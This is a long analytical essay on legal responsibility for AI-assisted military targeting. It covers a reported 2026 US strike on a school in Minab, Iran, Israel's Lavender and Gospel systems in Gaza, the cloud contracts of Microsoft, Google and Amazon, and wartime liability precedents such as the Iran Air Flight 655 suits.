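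In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and CNN's sources said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). As described, they were about the age of the data and did not identify the building as a school, so a commander who bypassed them knew that some entries might be wrong but not which ones.

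Several later checks could still have caught the error. US doctrine offers an optional process called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder could not establish whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Military lawyers also review targets, but, as Just Security notes, a legal review that starts from an outdated record will not expose the mistake in it.

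The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the centre. A senior commander, usually a three-star officer, must sign for each approved target. The Pentagon has not said who signed for this target.

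### What part the software played

The Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign and issued their coordinates, but no public account shows that it recommended this building. The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a list. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest.

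The two fullest accounts of the software's role differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while a naval base is a fixed target that staff choose long in advance. Human reviewers would also have checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software that compared old and new images, or a simple internet search, could have revealed the school.

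In September, Bloomberg reported a chain of failures, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises them as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Both accounts trace the error to an old record that people had failed to correct, but they differ on whether dependence on software made the error harder to catch. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point because its sources knew the inquiry's findings, while Albergotti's spoke less than three weeks after the strike. However, "heavy reliance" on the systems does not establish that any of them malfunctioned, and outsiders cannot tell which systems the officials meant without access to the inquiry. Staff could have requested the image comparison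 that Albergotti mentions, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's formal inquiry began in March under a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted the results in April, and Central Command has held them since, according to Cohen. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although the material could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that almost always follows a notable strike.

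Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth had promised to release them only "when the appropriate time is right". The Pentagon had published nothing by late September, and there has been no sign of a release since. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operation less than a month after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

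US officials have made contradictory statements instead of issuing a report. President Trump first suggested that Iran had fired the missile. According to Shalev, the head of Central Command, Admiral Cooper, acknowledged in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Weeks later Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us", but in July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, treats the Pentagon as having conceded responsibility, but AP found in July and September that the administration had not directly accepted it.

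### Sorting the failures

Whether a supplier shares the blame depends on which failures came from the product. The table lists what sources have reported about the military separately from what a court would need to find before it could fault the software. The last column is hypothetical.

| Reported failure | The military's part | What could lie in the product |
|---|---|---|
| The target entry still described a military site | The responsible office did not update it | Nothing, unless a supplier had agreed to check the entries |
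| The 2019 note never reached the database | Agencies ran unconnected systems | A missing link that the integrator had a contract to build |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | They put speed first | Alerts that were too frequent to be useful or too easy to dismiss |
| The old label passed into the strike plan | Planners chose the data and did not verify the result | Software that hid the entry's age or displayed unjustified confidence |
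| The final review missed the school | Commanders set the pace and the number of targets | An interface that encouraged approval without a look at new images |

The evidence that commanders were responsible is fairly strong. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of its intelligence. The alerts may even help the supplier, because if Maven displayed them, the software worked as intended and officers overrode it.

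Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, says that such systems let planners select datasets and can flag old data and prompt further checks. Bo concludes that failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. That makes configuration the military's responsibility, but company field engineers often set these systems up. When an officer and a Palantir employee configure a system together, it may be hard to separate the military's responsibility from the company's.

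The product looks most vulnerable in the fourth row. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in old DIA labels without a step to verify them, it may have "laundered" an error it did not create by making a decade-old classification look like confident analysis. To test this, an investigator would need the system's logs and the screen that the approving officer saw. The Pentagon controls those logs, which would also matter in any lawsuit against a supplier.

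### Why the state is responsible even for a mistake

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is simple for the armed forces, because a rule dating from the Hague Convention of 1907 and repeated in Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. The rule applies regardless of which officer approved the target or whether that officer followed instructions.

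Lawyers disagree about which obligation the strike breached. Rona doubts that it violated the principle of distinction if the attackers honestly believed that the building belonged to the base, but considers it almost certain that they breached the duty to take precautions. Boothby (2026) writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the strike appears to have breached distinction as well, because the missiles hit a civilian object. Just Security agrees that distinction is an objective rule, but notes that the United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief sufficient for compliance. According to Kumar, more than 100 US-based experts, including Michael Schmitt, a critic of the Red Cross guidance, concluded in April that the strike probably violated IHL.

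The argument about precautions is stronger because it does not depend on how far an honest belief excuses the attack. Commanders must take feasible precautions, and conditions here favoured careful checking. The school was a fixed building with murals and its own website. The strike came on the first day of the war, after a long build-up that gave planners, in Boothby's words, "every incentive and opportunity" to choose targets with care. Commanders who choose the start date and the number of targets have a weak claim that they lacked time.

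Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that when software helps select targets, commanders must check the system's reliability as well as the target itself. This applies an older principle, stated by the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets.

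Boothby also faults Iran for locating a school so close to a military compound, which appears to breach a defender's duty to protect civilians under its control. Iran may have to answer for that, but a defender's breach does not release the attacker from its duty to verify its target.

The standard rules for attributing a contractor's acts to a state are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A private person's conduct counts as the state's in two situations relevant here: when the state's law empowers that person to exercise governmental authority, and when the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Suppose a contractor's field engineer had switched off an alert about old data. If an officer had asked for the change, it would count as an act of the United States. If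 the engineer had made the change by mistake while installing an update, attribution would be doubtful, because US staffing rules reserve combat decisions to officials and the US government would deny having controlled that detail.

In most cases the doubt changes little about the state's responsibility. An officer still approved the attack, and the armed forces still had the duty to verify the target. The United States could not escape responsibility by proving that Palantir's software was faulty. These rules make the state responsible but give victims no claim against a private company.

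### Reparation and condolence payments

A state responsible for a breach of international law must make full reparation. Restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation, is impossible for the dead. Compensation covers losses that a court or commission can value in money, such as medical care and lost income. Satisfaction can be an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* adds rehabilitation, which for the wounded children of Minab might mean years of surgery and psychological care. The state must also investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute.

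The United States has usually preferred voluntary (*ex gratia*) payments, which express sympathy without admitting a wrong. After a US aircraft destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Families may value such payments, which can arrive faster than a court judgment. But the paying state chooses the amount without measuring their loss, and they cannot appeal if it pays nothing. Barakat, for example, could not appeal when the Pentagon rejected his claim after the Barisha raid.

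Victims can rarely enforce the legal duty, because under the traditional rules the claim belongs to their state. Iran could demand reparation on behalf of the families, but it would need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A 1955 friendship treaty once allowed Iran to bring cases there, but Washington ended the treaty after the court ruled against the United States in 2018. Action by the Security Council would face an American veto.

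The families would do no better by suing on their own. In US courts, the combatant-activities exception keeps the government immune from claims arising from wartime combat, and a separate exception does the same for injuries suffered abroad. An Iranian court could rule in the families' favour, but the United States would invoke state immunity. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice held that this immunity protects a state from foreign civil claims over what its armed forces did in war, even if their conduct was criminal. Some victims might therefore sue the supplier, a private company that lacks sovereign immunity but has other defences.

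Diplomacy sometimes secures compensation when courts cannot. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. The United States later agreed to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. China had diplomatic leverage and good reason to press its claim. The families in Minab depend on Iran's government to press theirs, but it is at war with the United States and, according to Amnesty International, has exploited their suffering for propaganda.

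### When a mistaken attack is a crime

Unlike state responsibility, criminal responsibility requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. A planner who believed that the school was a naval building did not intend to attack a school. Just Security considers a prosecution on this charge unlikely to succeed, because even gross negligence falls short of intent and knowledge.

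A failure to take precautions is not a separate crime under the statute. Rona, who worked on the definitions of the statute's crimes for the ICRC, recalls that the drafters left it out because they thought the standard was too vague to punish. Such a failure can still serve as evidence. Bo argues that the failures at Minab were so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that planners could hardly deny either intent or conscious acceptance of the risk. That went too far on the facts known in March, because staff who never open the file can be careless without consciously accepting the risk. Later reports of bypassed warnings make the argument much stronger.

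Those reports matter to the question of recklessness, which lies between negligence and intent. A reckless planner sees a risk and takes it without justification, whereas a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a reasonable planner would have seen. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its *Galić* judgment of 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", the term that Additional Protocol I uses. The ICRC takes the same view of war crimes generally. Antonio Cassese, the tribunal's first president, gave the example of someone who takes a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians by shelling a town, without wanting them to die.

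American military law reads "wilfully" more narrowly and, as Kumar explains, generally takes it to mean deliberately. After the Kunduz strike, the Pentagon accepted that personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but said the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. The tribunal's reading has better support in international case law, but a prosecutor relying on it would still have to show that a particular commander saw the warnings, understood that they might apply to places like the school and had no good reason to go ahead.

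US law may offer other charges. Rona argues that the federal War Crimes Act covers the strike because it incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take all necessary steps to spare certain buildings. The rule lists buildings devoted to religion, art, science and charity but not schools, so his argument depends on reading the list broadly. Just Security prefers a lesser charge, dereliction of duty under military law, which requires only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. This fits an officer who should have updated or checked the entry. But the charge understates the gravity of killing more than a hundred children, and it would not apply to a civilian such as Hegseth.

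### The responsibility of commanders

Commanders can be guilty in two ways. A commander who personally approves an unlawful attack with the necessary state of mind is responsible for that decision like anyone else. Command responsibility, in the technical sense, applies when subordinates commit a crime. A commander with effective control over them is liable if he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime or to have the authorities investigate it afterwards.

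The Rome Statute sets two standards of knowledge. A military commander must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that forces were committing or about to commit a crime. A civilian superior must have known or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated it. Just Security doubts that commanders are liable for Minab, partly because it applies the second standard, which the statute reserves for superiors who do not act as military commanders. It also doubted their liability because there was no evidence at the time that anyone had warned them about the wrong classification. CNN's sources have since supplied evidence of a general warning, but not of a specific one.

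A more fundamental obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and perhaps no subordinate committed one. The analyst who left the entry unchanged was at most careless, and a missile crew that received coordinates for a naval base had no reason to question them. Rona notes that subordinates are liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful or if the orders were manifestly unlawful. When ignorance is spread across an organisation, every subordinate may be innocent of a war crime, even though the commander had the best view of the overall risk. The stronger case against the commander is then one of direct responsibility, based on the decision to bypass the warnings.

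The Belgrade bombing is a discouraging precedent for prosecutors. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor advised against holding either the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible for bombing the embassy, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. Central Command's officers could make the same argument about the DIA, but it would be less persuasive if they had been warned that the information was old.

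Rona thinks those who set policy may be easier to prosecute than those who fired the weapons. Hegseth has called for "maximum lethality" over "tepid legality" and dismissed "stupid rules of engagement". Such remarks could become evidence, but only if a prosecutor showed that they led to changes in the rules or staffing, and that those changes led to the strike. The cuts to the team that updated no-strike lists look like the most promising link, but the incorrect entry predated Hegseth's time in office by several years.

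There is no obvious court to try the case, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over events on Iranian territory by making a declaration, as Ukraine did before joining, but that could also expose Iranian officials to investigation for crimes against protesters. Some other countries can try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, which might make travel risky for the Americans involved. Rona sees no prospect of an American prosecution under the present administration. A later administration could still bring charges, because no time limit applies to war crimes that caused death. However, a presidential pardon would prevent prosecution in federal courts.

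### The UN finding and the American reply

The UN Human Rights Council created the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022 to examine the repression of protests. On 17 September 2026, the mission published its findings on the strike. Its three members interviewed 73 people for the whole report and used satellite images, video and analysis of munitions. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information and meetings, according to NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026).

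The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", so the damage did not come from a stray missile or from the attack on the base next door. It also found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and that nobody was using it for military purposes. The mission held that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reported from Reuters. It therefore found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that day on a sports complex in Lamerd, for which Central Command denies responsibility.

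The mission chose the charge of indiscriminate attack, which means an attack that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective. It therefore did not have to claim that anyone wanted to hit a school. Rona had observed in March that the label normally applies to attackers who are indifferent to what they hit, which does not easily describe a precision strike on a chosen building. The mission in effect answers that aiming precisely at a building without finding out what it is can also be a form of indifference. This is a reasonable extension of the rule, but a defence lawyer would contest it. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, cautions that the destruction of civilian housing by rockets does not always amount to an indiscriminate attack, let alone a war crime.

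The evidence of awareness is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. According to Reuters, the report says that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. Press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry describe an old entry for a fixed military site and do not mention a commander. Both could be true if the entry put the building on the list and the intelligence about the commander determined when to strike. Only the withheld files could confirm this. The mission made its finding about a state, on "reasonable grounds", which is a standard for deciding whether to investigate further. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt against a named person.

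The mission called on the United States and Iran to provide full reparation to victims. Its report is not binding, but prosecutors could use the evidence the mission collected. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly replied that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict and accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had withdrawn from the council. The withdrawal does not affect the country's duties to verify targets, investigate and make reparation, which come from customary law and the Geneva Conventions.

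## Israel's targeting systems in Gaza and their cloud suppliers

Outsiders still do not know whether software recommended the school in Minab, but far more is public about the war in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers have described how their systems recommended people and buildings to bomb, and leaked documents show that American technology companies sold the Israeli military storage, AI tools and engineering help. The military reportedly built the targeting systems itself, so anyone who wants to hold a supplier responsible has to connect its products or services to those systems.

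### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The Israeli military first used AI to generate targets in May 2021, during an 11-day campaign in Gaza that it later called its first "AI war", according to Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network that favours sanctions against the suppliers. Most of the detail about the three best-known systems comes from articles that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in November 2023 and April 2024. His sources for the second article were six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023.

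| System | What it recommends | Reported data | Reported builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Buildings and other structures | Surveillance data, including imagery and intercepts | Israeli military intelligence |
| Lavender | People suspected of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad | Phone contacts, chat groups, changes of phone and address | Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit |
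| Where's Daddy | The moment to attack a listed person, usually on arrival at the family home | Location tracking, largely through phones | The military; the unit is not public |

Lavender scores each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it searches for similar patterns among the rest of the population. Commanders choose the score above which a person becomes a target. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Civilians with similar habits could therefore receive high scores.

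These officers said Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged that around 90 percent were correct. The military then let officers act on the list without examining the data behind each name. They spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups do not use women as fighters. They were allowed to accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior member of these groups.

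The Israeli military denied much of this. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one.

Other evidence casts doubt on that last denial. The Guardian found footage of a 2023 conference at which a senior Unit 8200 officer described using machine learning to find Hamas commanders during the 2021 fighting. The officer stressed that people made the final decisions. The military had also described the Gospel on its website as a tool that produces recommendations for analysts. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, which supported another part of Abraham's account.

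No outsider has audited the 37,000 names, the error rate or the review time, and the military has published no figures of its own. Officers did not attack everyone on the list, so 37,000 is not a death toll. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025), a legal warning to Microsoft, cites reporting that the military's own data implied that 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure covers every kind of attack, so it cannot be used to check what the officers said about Lavender.

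### Twenty seconds of human approval

An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made a decision, but the check is useful only if it can catch the system's mistakes. Suppose Lavender lists 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not militants, and ten of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only each person's sex removes the ten women but leaves the other 90 mistakes, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 9.

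Al-Shabaka writes that this check made all Palestinian males legitimate targets. Abraham's account is narrower, saying that officers applied the check only to people whom Lavender had already listed, though even then it would not have protected a man listed by mistake.

Automation bias helps explain why officers might accept such a procedure. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants with an imperfect automated aid missed far more of the events that the aid failed to flag than participants without one, although both groups had reliable instruments. In Gaza, the officers reportedly did not look at the data behind each name, and they worked under pressure to produce more targets.

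Psychology is only part of the explanation, because commanders reportedly chose this procedure. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending an hour on each person's calls and contacts would take the same officer nearly 18 years. An armed force that wants a list that long within weeks must either employ many analysts or accept the system's recommendations with little checking.

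The 90 percent figure could also overstate the list's accuracy. Abraham's sources said commanders sometimes lowered the required score when they ran short of targets. If that added 500 names to the hypothetical list, and 30 percent of them were wrong, the list would contain 250 mistakes among 1,500 people, or nearly 17 percent. The original sample would no longer represent the list officers were using. Where's Daddy added a separate source of error, since a listed man may give his phone to a relative or leave home before the bomb falls. Human Rights Watch warned in September 2024 that phone location data was not precise enough for decisions about attacks.

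In the military's defense, the 20-second check was one step in the process and mostly concerned junior suspects, while other staff planned the strike and estimated civilian deaths. Nobody has published a comparable error rate for human analysts, so Lavender may have been at least as accurate as they were. But if the officers' account is right, briefly checking a person's sex did not satisfy the duty to verify targets or the presumption of civilian status, and the commanders who approved the procedure were at fault.

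### What the companies sold

The Israeli army ran an internal cloud for military applications. According to the Abolitionist Law Center, this system could not handle the surge in data at the start of the war, and the army turned to commercial suppliers. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who headed the army's central computing unit, credited them in July 2024 with "very significant operational effectiveness". Her remark is good evidence that the commercial services helped the war effort, but it does not show that Lavender or the Gospel ran on them.

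Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. Israel chose the two companies in April 2021. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2026), a warning addressed to Google, describes a "digital marketplace" of services for the defence ministry and the military. The contract requires two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, to buy their cloud services from Google and Amazon.

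Google has said it does not direct Nimbus at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Several reported facts are in tension with that statement. According to Al-Shabaka, Google signed a contract in March 2024 to build a "landing zone" through which military units could enter its cloud. After October 2023, Google employees pressed colleagues to meet the military's requests for more AI access, and in February 2026 a whistleblower alleged that the company had helped an Israeli military contractor with AI. None of these reports identifies a target that Google's tools helped select.

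The notice also says that soldiers used the face recognition in Google Photos to build a "hit list". Anyone can use Google Photos, so this does not show that Google agreed to help. Besides storing surveillance data for military intelligence, Amazon reportedly gave direct help in verifying targets for air strikes. If an employee did that for a planned strike, the work would closely resemble the field engineer's in the Gulf example, and the employee might have taken a direct part in hostilities. The public evidence does not identify such an employee.

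Microsoft's role is the best documented. In 2021 Unit 8200 agreed with the company to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit customised it, and an internal document described their contact as "daily, top down and bottom up". By July 2025 the military had 11,500 terabytes of data there, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Most of it was stored in the Netherlands. Leaked records also show that the military's use of Microsoft's AI products was 64 times higher in March 2024 than in September 2023, and that the defence ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support for about $10 million.

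Intelligence sources told reporters that officers used the stored calls to help identify bombing targets and to study who was near a planned strike. Officers could also search transcribed conversations for people giving directions, then compare the results with the military's own AI system to find a location. This is the clearest reported connection between a commercial cloud and target selection, although the military's system produced the location and nobody has published the record of a particular strike.

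Microsoft (2025) says that armed forces typically use their own or defence contractors' software for such operations, and that it has not supplied such software to the Israeli defence ministry.

Palantir agreed a strategic partnership with the ministry in January 2024 to support war-related missions. Al-Shabaka treats the partnership as direct support for the campaign in Gaza, but its terms are not public. Palantir has denied any part in Lavender or the Gospel. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Updated Factual and Legal Findings* (2025) accuses Google, Amazon and Microsoft of complicity, but recommends further investigation of Palantir and other companies.

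| Supplier | What the public evidence supports | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud and AI sales to the government, including the military | Its tools helped select particular targets |
| Amazon | Nimbus services and storage for military intelligence | Its staff helped verify targets |
| Microsoft | Storage, AI services and engineering support for military units | The stored calls led to particular unlawful strikes |
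| Palantir | A wartime partnership with the defence ministry | Its software produced target lists in Gaza |

### Microsoft's review and withdrawal

Microsoft initially said, in a May 2025 statement, that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence, after interviews with dozens of employees, that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers or how the Israeli government used other suppliers' clouds.

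On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported on the phone-call archive. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, and seven weeks after the article appeared it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president told staff that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service, according to Davies and Abraham (2025, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*).

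Microsoft acted over mass surveillance of civilians. It made no finding that its services had contributed to an unlawful strike, and it kept supplying other parts of the military. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the factual findings unchanged. In it, the company promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them and to give employees new ways to raise concerns.

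Throughout the inquiry, Microsoft refused on privacy grounds to look at the ministry's data. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. A cloud supplier may therefore be unable to tell whether a customer's files hold payrolls or intercepted calls. But the lawyers found their evidence in Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and internal documents, some of which must have existed when the first review found nothing. A supplier's lack of access to content therefore only partly determines what it could have known.

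Knowledge can also stay with a few employees. Google reportedly has a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who receive government information that they may not share with the rest of the company. A court would have to decide whether to attribute those employees' knowledge to the company. One of Microsoft's follow-up steps is to re-examine how it handles staff security clearances outside the United States. The head of its Israeli subsidiary left after the inquiry, along with other senior staff, and the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

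The withdrawal showed that a supplier can cut off a military customer during a war. Lawfare compared this power to a "kill switch" over state surveillance. But the withdrawal did not destroy the archive. Unit 8200 had quickly moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch servers after The Guardian's first story, reportedly to Amazon, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. One company's refusal may achieve little if a competitor will take the work.

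Google and Amazon may also be less free to restrict Israel's use of their products. Abraham reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract forbids them to do so, even if that use breaches their usual terms. Adjusted terms written with the Israeli government already replace Google's general ban on uses that can cause death or serious harm. A company that agrees not to restrict a customer's use cannot easily argue later that it had no power to stop, because it was free to refuse the contract.

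### The notices to Microsoft and Google

On 2 December 2025, seven advocacy groups sent their notice to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and to Smith. Besides the Unit 8200 archive, the notice lists services to other military bodies, including messaging for the air force unit that manages the "target bank" and technology for a registry that tracks Palestinians' movements. Three groups sent the notice to Google, which is mainly about Nimbus, on 19 May 2026.

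Both notices allege that the companies aided and abetted genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. They cite the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners bring certain international law claims in US courts, and state laws on wrongful death and assault. They also warn of criminal charges under US law and, for individual officers, at the International Criminal Court, which cannot try companies. US courts now largely bar the international law claims.

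The notices were written by accusers and overstate the evidence in places. The notice to Microsoft says that AI tools "even automate" Israel's strikes, but in the published accounts officers approve them. Both notices say that the International Court of Justice found it plausible in January 2024 that Israel was committing genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later explained that the court had instead found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide. A UN commission of inquiry did conclude in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies.

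European privacy law offers another way to hold suppliers accountable. The Microsoft notice argues that the company unlawfully processed Palestinians' data in the Netherlands and Ireland, and puts the maximum fine at $11.27 billion, or 4 percent of annual turnover. A regulator would not need to connect the data to any strike, which is the hardest part of the other legal theories. A fine would therefore not establish responsibility for anyone's death.

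Microsoft did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Centre invited it to answer the allegations. It had promised in August 2025 to publish its factual findings but released only a summary. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 some of the same groups sent Microsoft a second warning, which accused it of an "unacceptable lack of urgency and transparency" and asked for the full factual report. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Google’s Aiding of Israel’s Genocide Against Palestinians Exposes Company* (2026), in which the senders announced their notice to Google, contains no reply from the company.

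Neither notice appears to have led to a lawsuit over a strike in Gaza. On the day of the second notice, two groups used documents from a Microsoft whistleblower to file a complaint with the Dutch privacy regulator. The complaint concerns an Israeli government app that Palestinians use, not a targeting system, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026).

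A formal notice may still matter in a later case, because complicity claims usually require proof that the supplier knew its help would assist a crime. Without one, a plaintiff must use news reports, staff protests and internal emails to establish what executives knew. The notice records the date, the recipients, and the units and services at issue. If Microsoft kept supplying the target-bank unit after 2 December 2025, its leaders could hardly claim that they had not been told of the risk.

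Receiving an allegation does not by itself mean that a company knows it is true. Microsoft could argue that it investigated and stopped the services for which it found evidence of misuse. A plaintiff would reply that Microsoft chose not to examine the data, even though the notice had given it reason to look further. That reply would be stronger if the notice identified a particular service and a particular series of strikes than if it contained only a general allegation that the company enabled a whole war.

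A notice also cannot prove what a company knew before receiving it. According to the groups, more than 74,000 people had died in Gaza by December 2026, about 1,400 of them after the October 2025 ceasefire, so a plaintiff would need older evidence for nearly all the deaths. Against Google, that evidence could include reports from before it joined Nimbus, in which internal and outside consultants advised it to withhold certain technologies from the Israeli military because of the risk of human rights violations. Those reports show that Google foresaw a general danger in 2021, but a court could still ask what it knew about the later attacks.

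## Lawsuits for negligence and defective products: from Iran Air Flight 655 to Hencely v. Fluor

American courts have already dealt with a suit much like the one a family might bring over a wrong target recommendation. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian Airbus, and killed all 290 people aboard. Relatives of the dead sued companies that had helped to build Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, and lost. In April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the kind of protection that had defeated them, so a similar suit would now be harder to dismiss at the start, though still difficult to win.

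### Iran Air Flight 655

During the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy protected Kuwaiti tankers in the Persian Gulf and repeatedly fought Iranian forces there. On the morning of the shooting, the Vincennes sent a helicopter to investigate reports of Iranian gunboats. After someone allegedly fired on the helicopter, the ship crossed into Iranian waters and attacked the boats. Minutes later the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and the ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter.

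In *Koohi v. United States*, the relatives accused the United States of operating the ship negligently. They also sued General Electric, RCA and other companies, alleging that design defects in Aegis had contributed to the mistaken identification. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided the case in 1992.

Families of four other passengers sued the United States and twelve contractors in a separate case. Their claims included negligent manufacture, breach of warranty and strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California treated the case as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. Judge Tashima reasoned that the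 claims called the Navy's decisions into question, and that courts had no standard for judging whether a crew in combat had taken reasonable care.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed and held that courts can review military action that injures civilians, even in wartime and even when the civilians are enemy nationals. It relied on a 1900 Supreme Court decision that ordered the Navy to return two Spanish fishing boats. It also stressed that the relatives sought only damages, which a judge can award without telling a commander how to fight.

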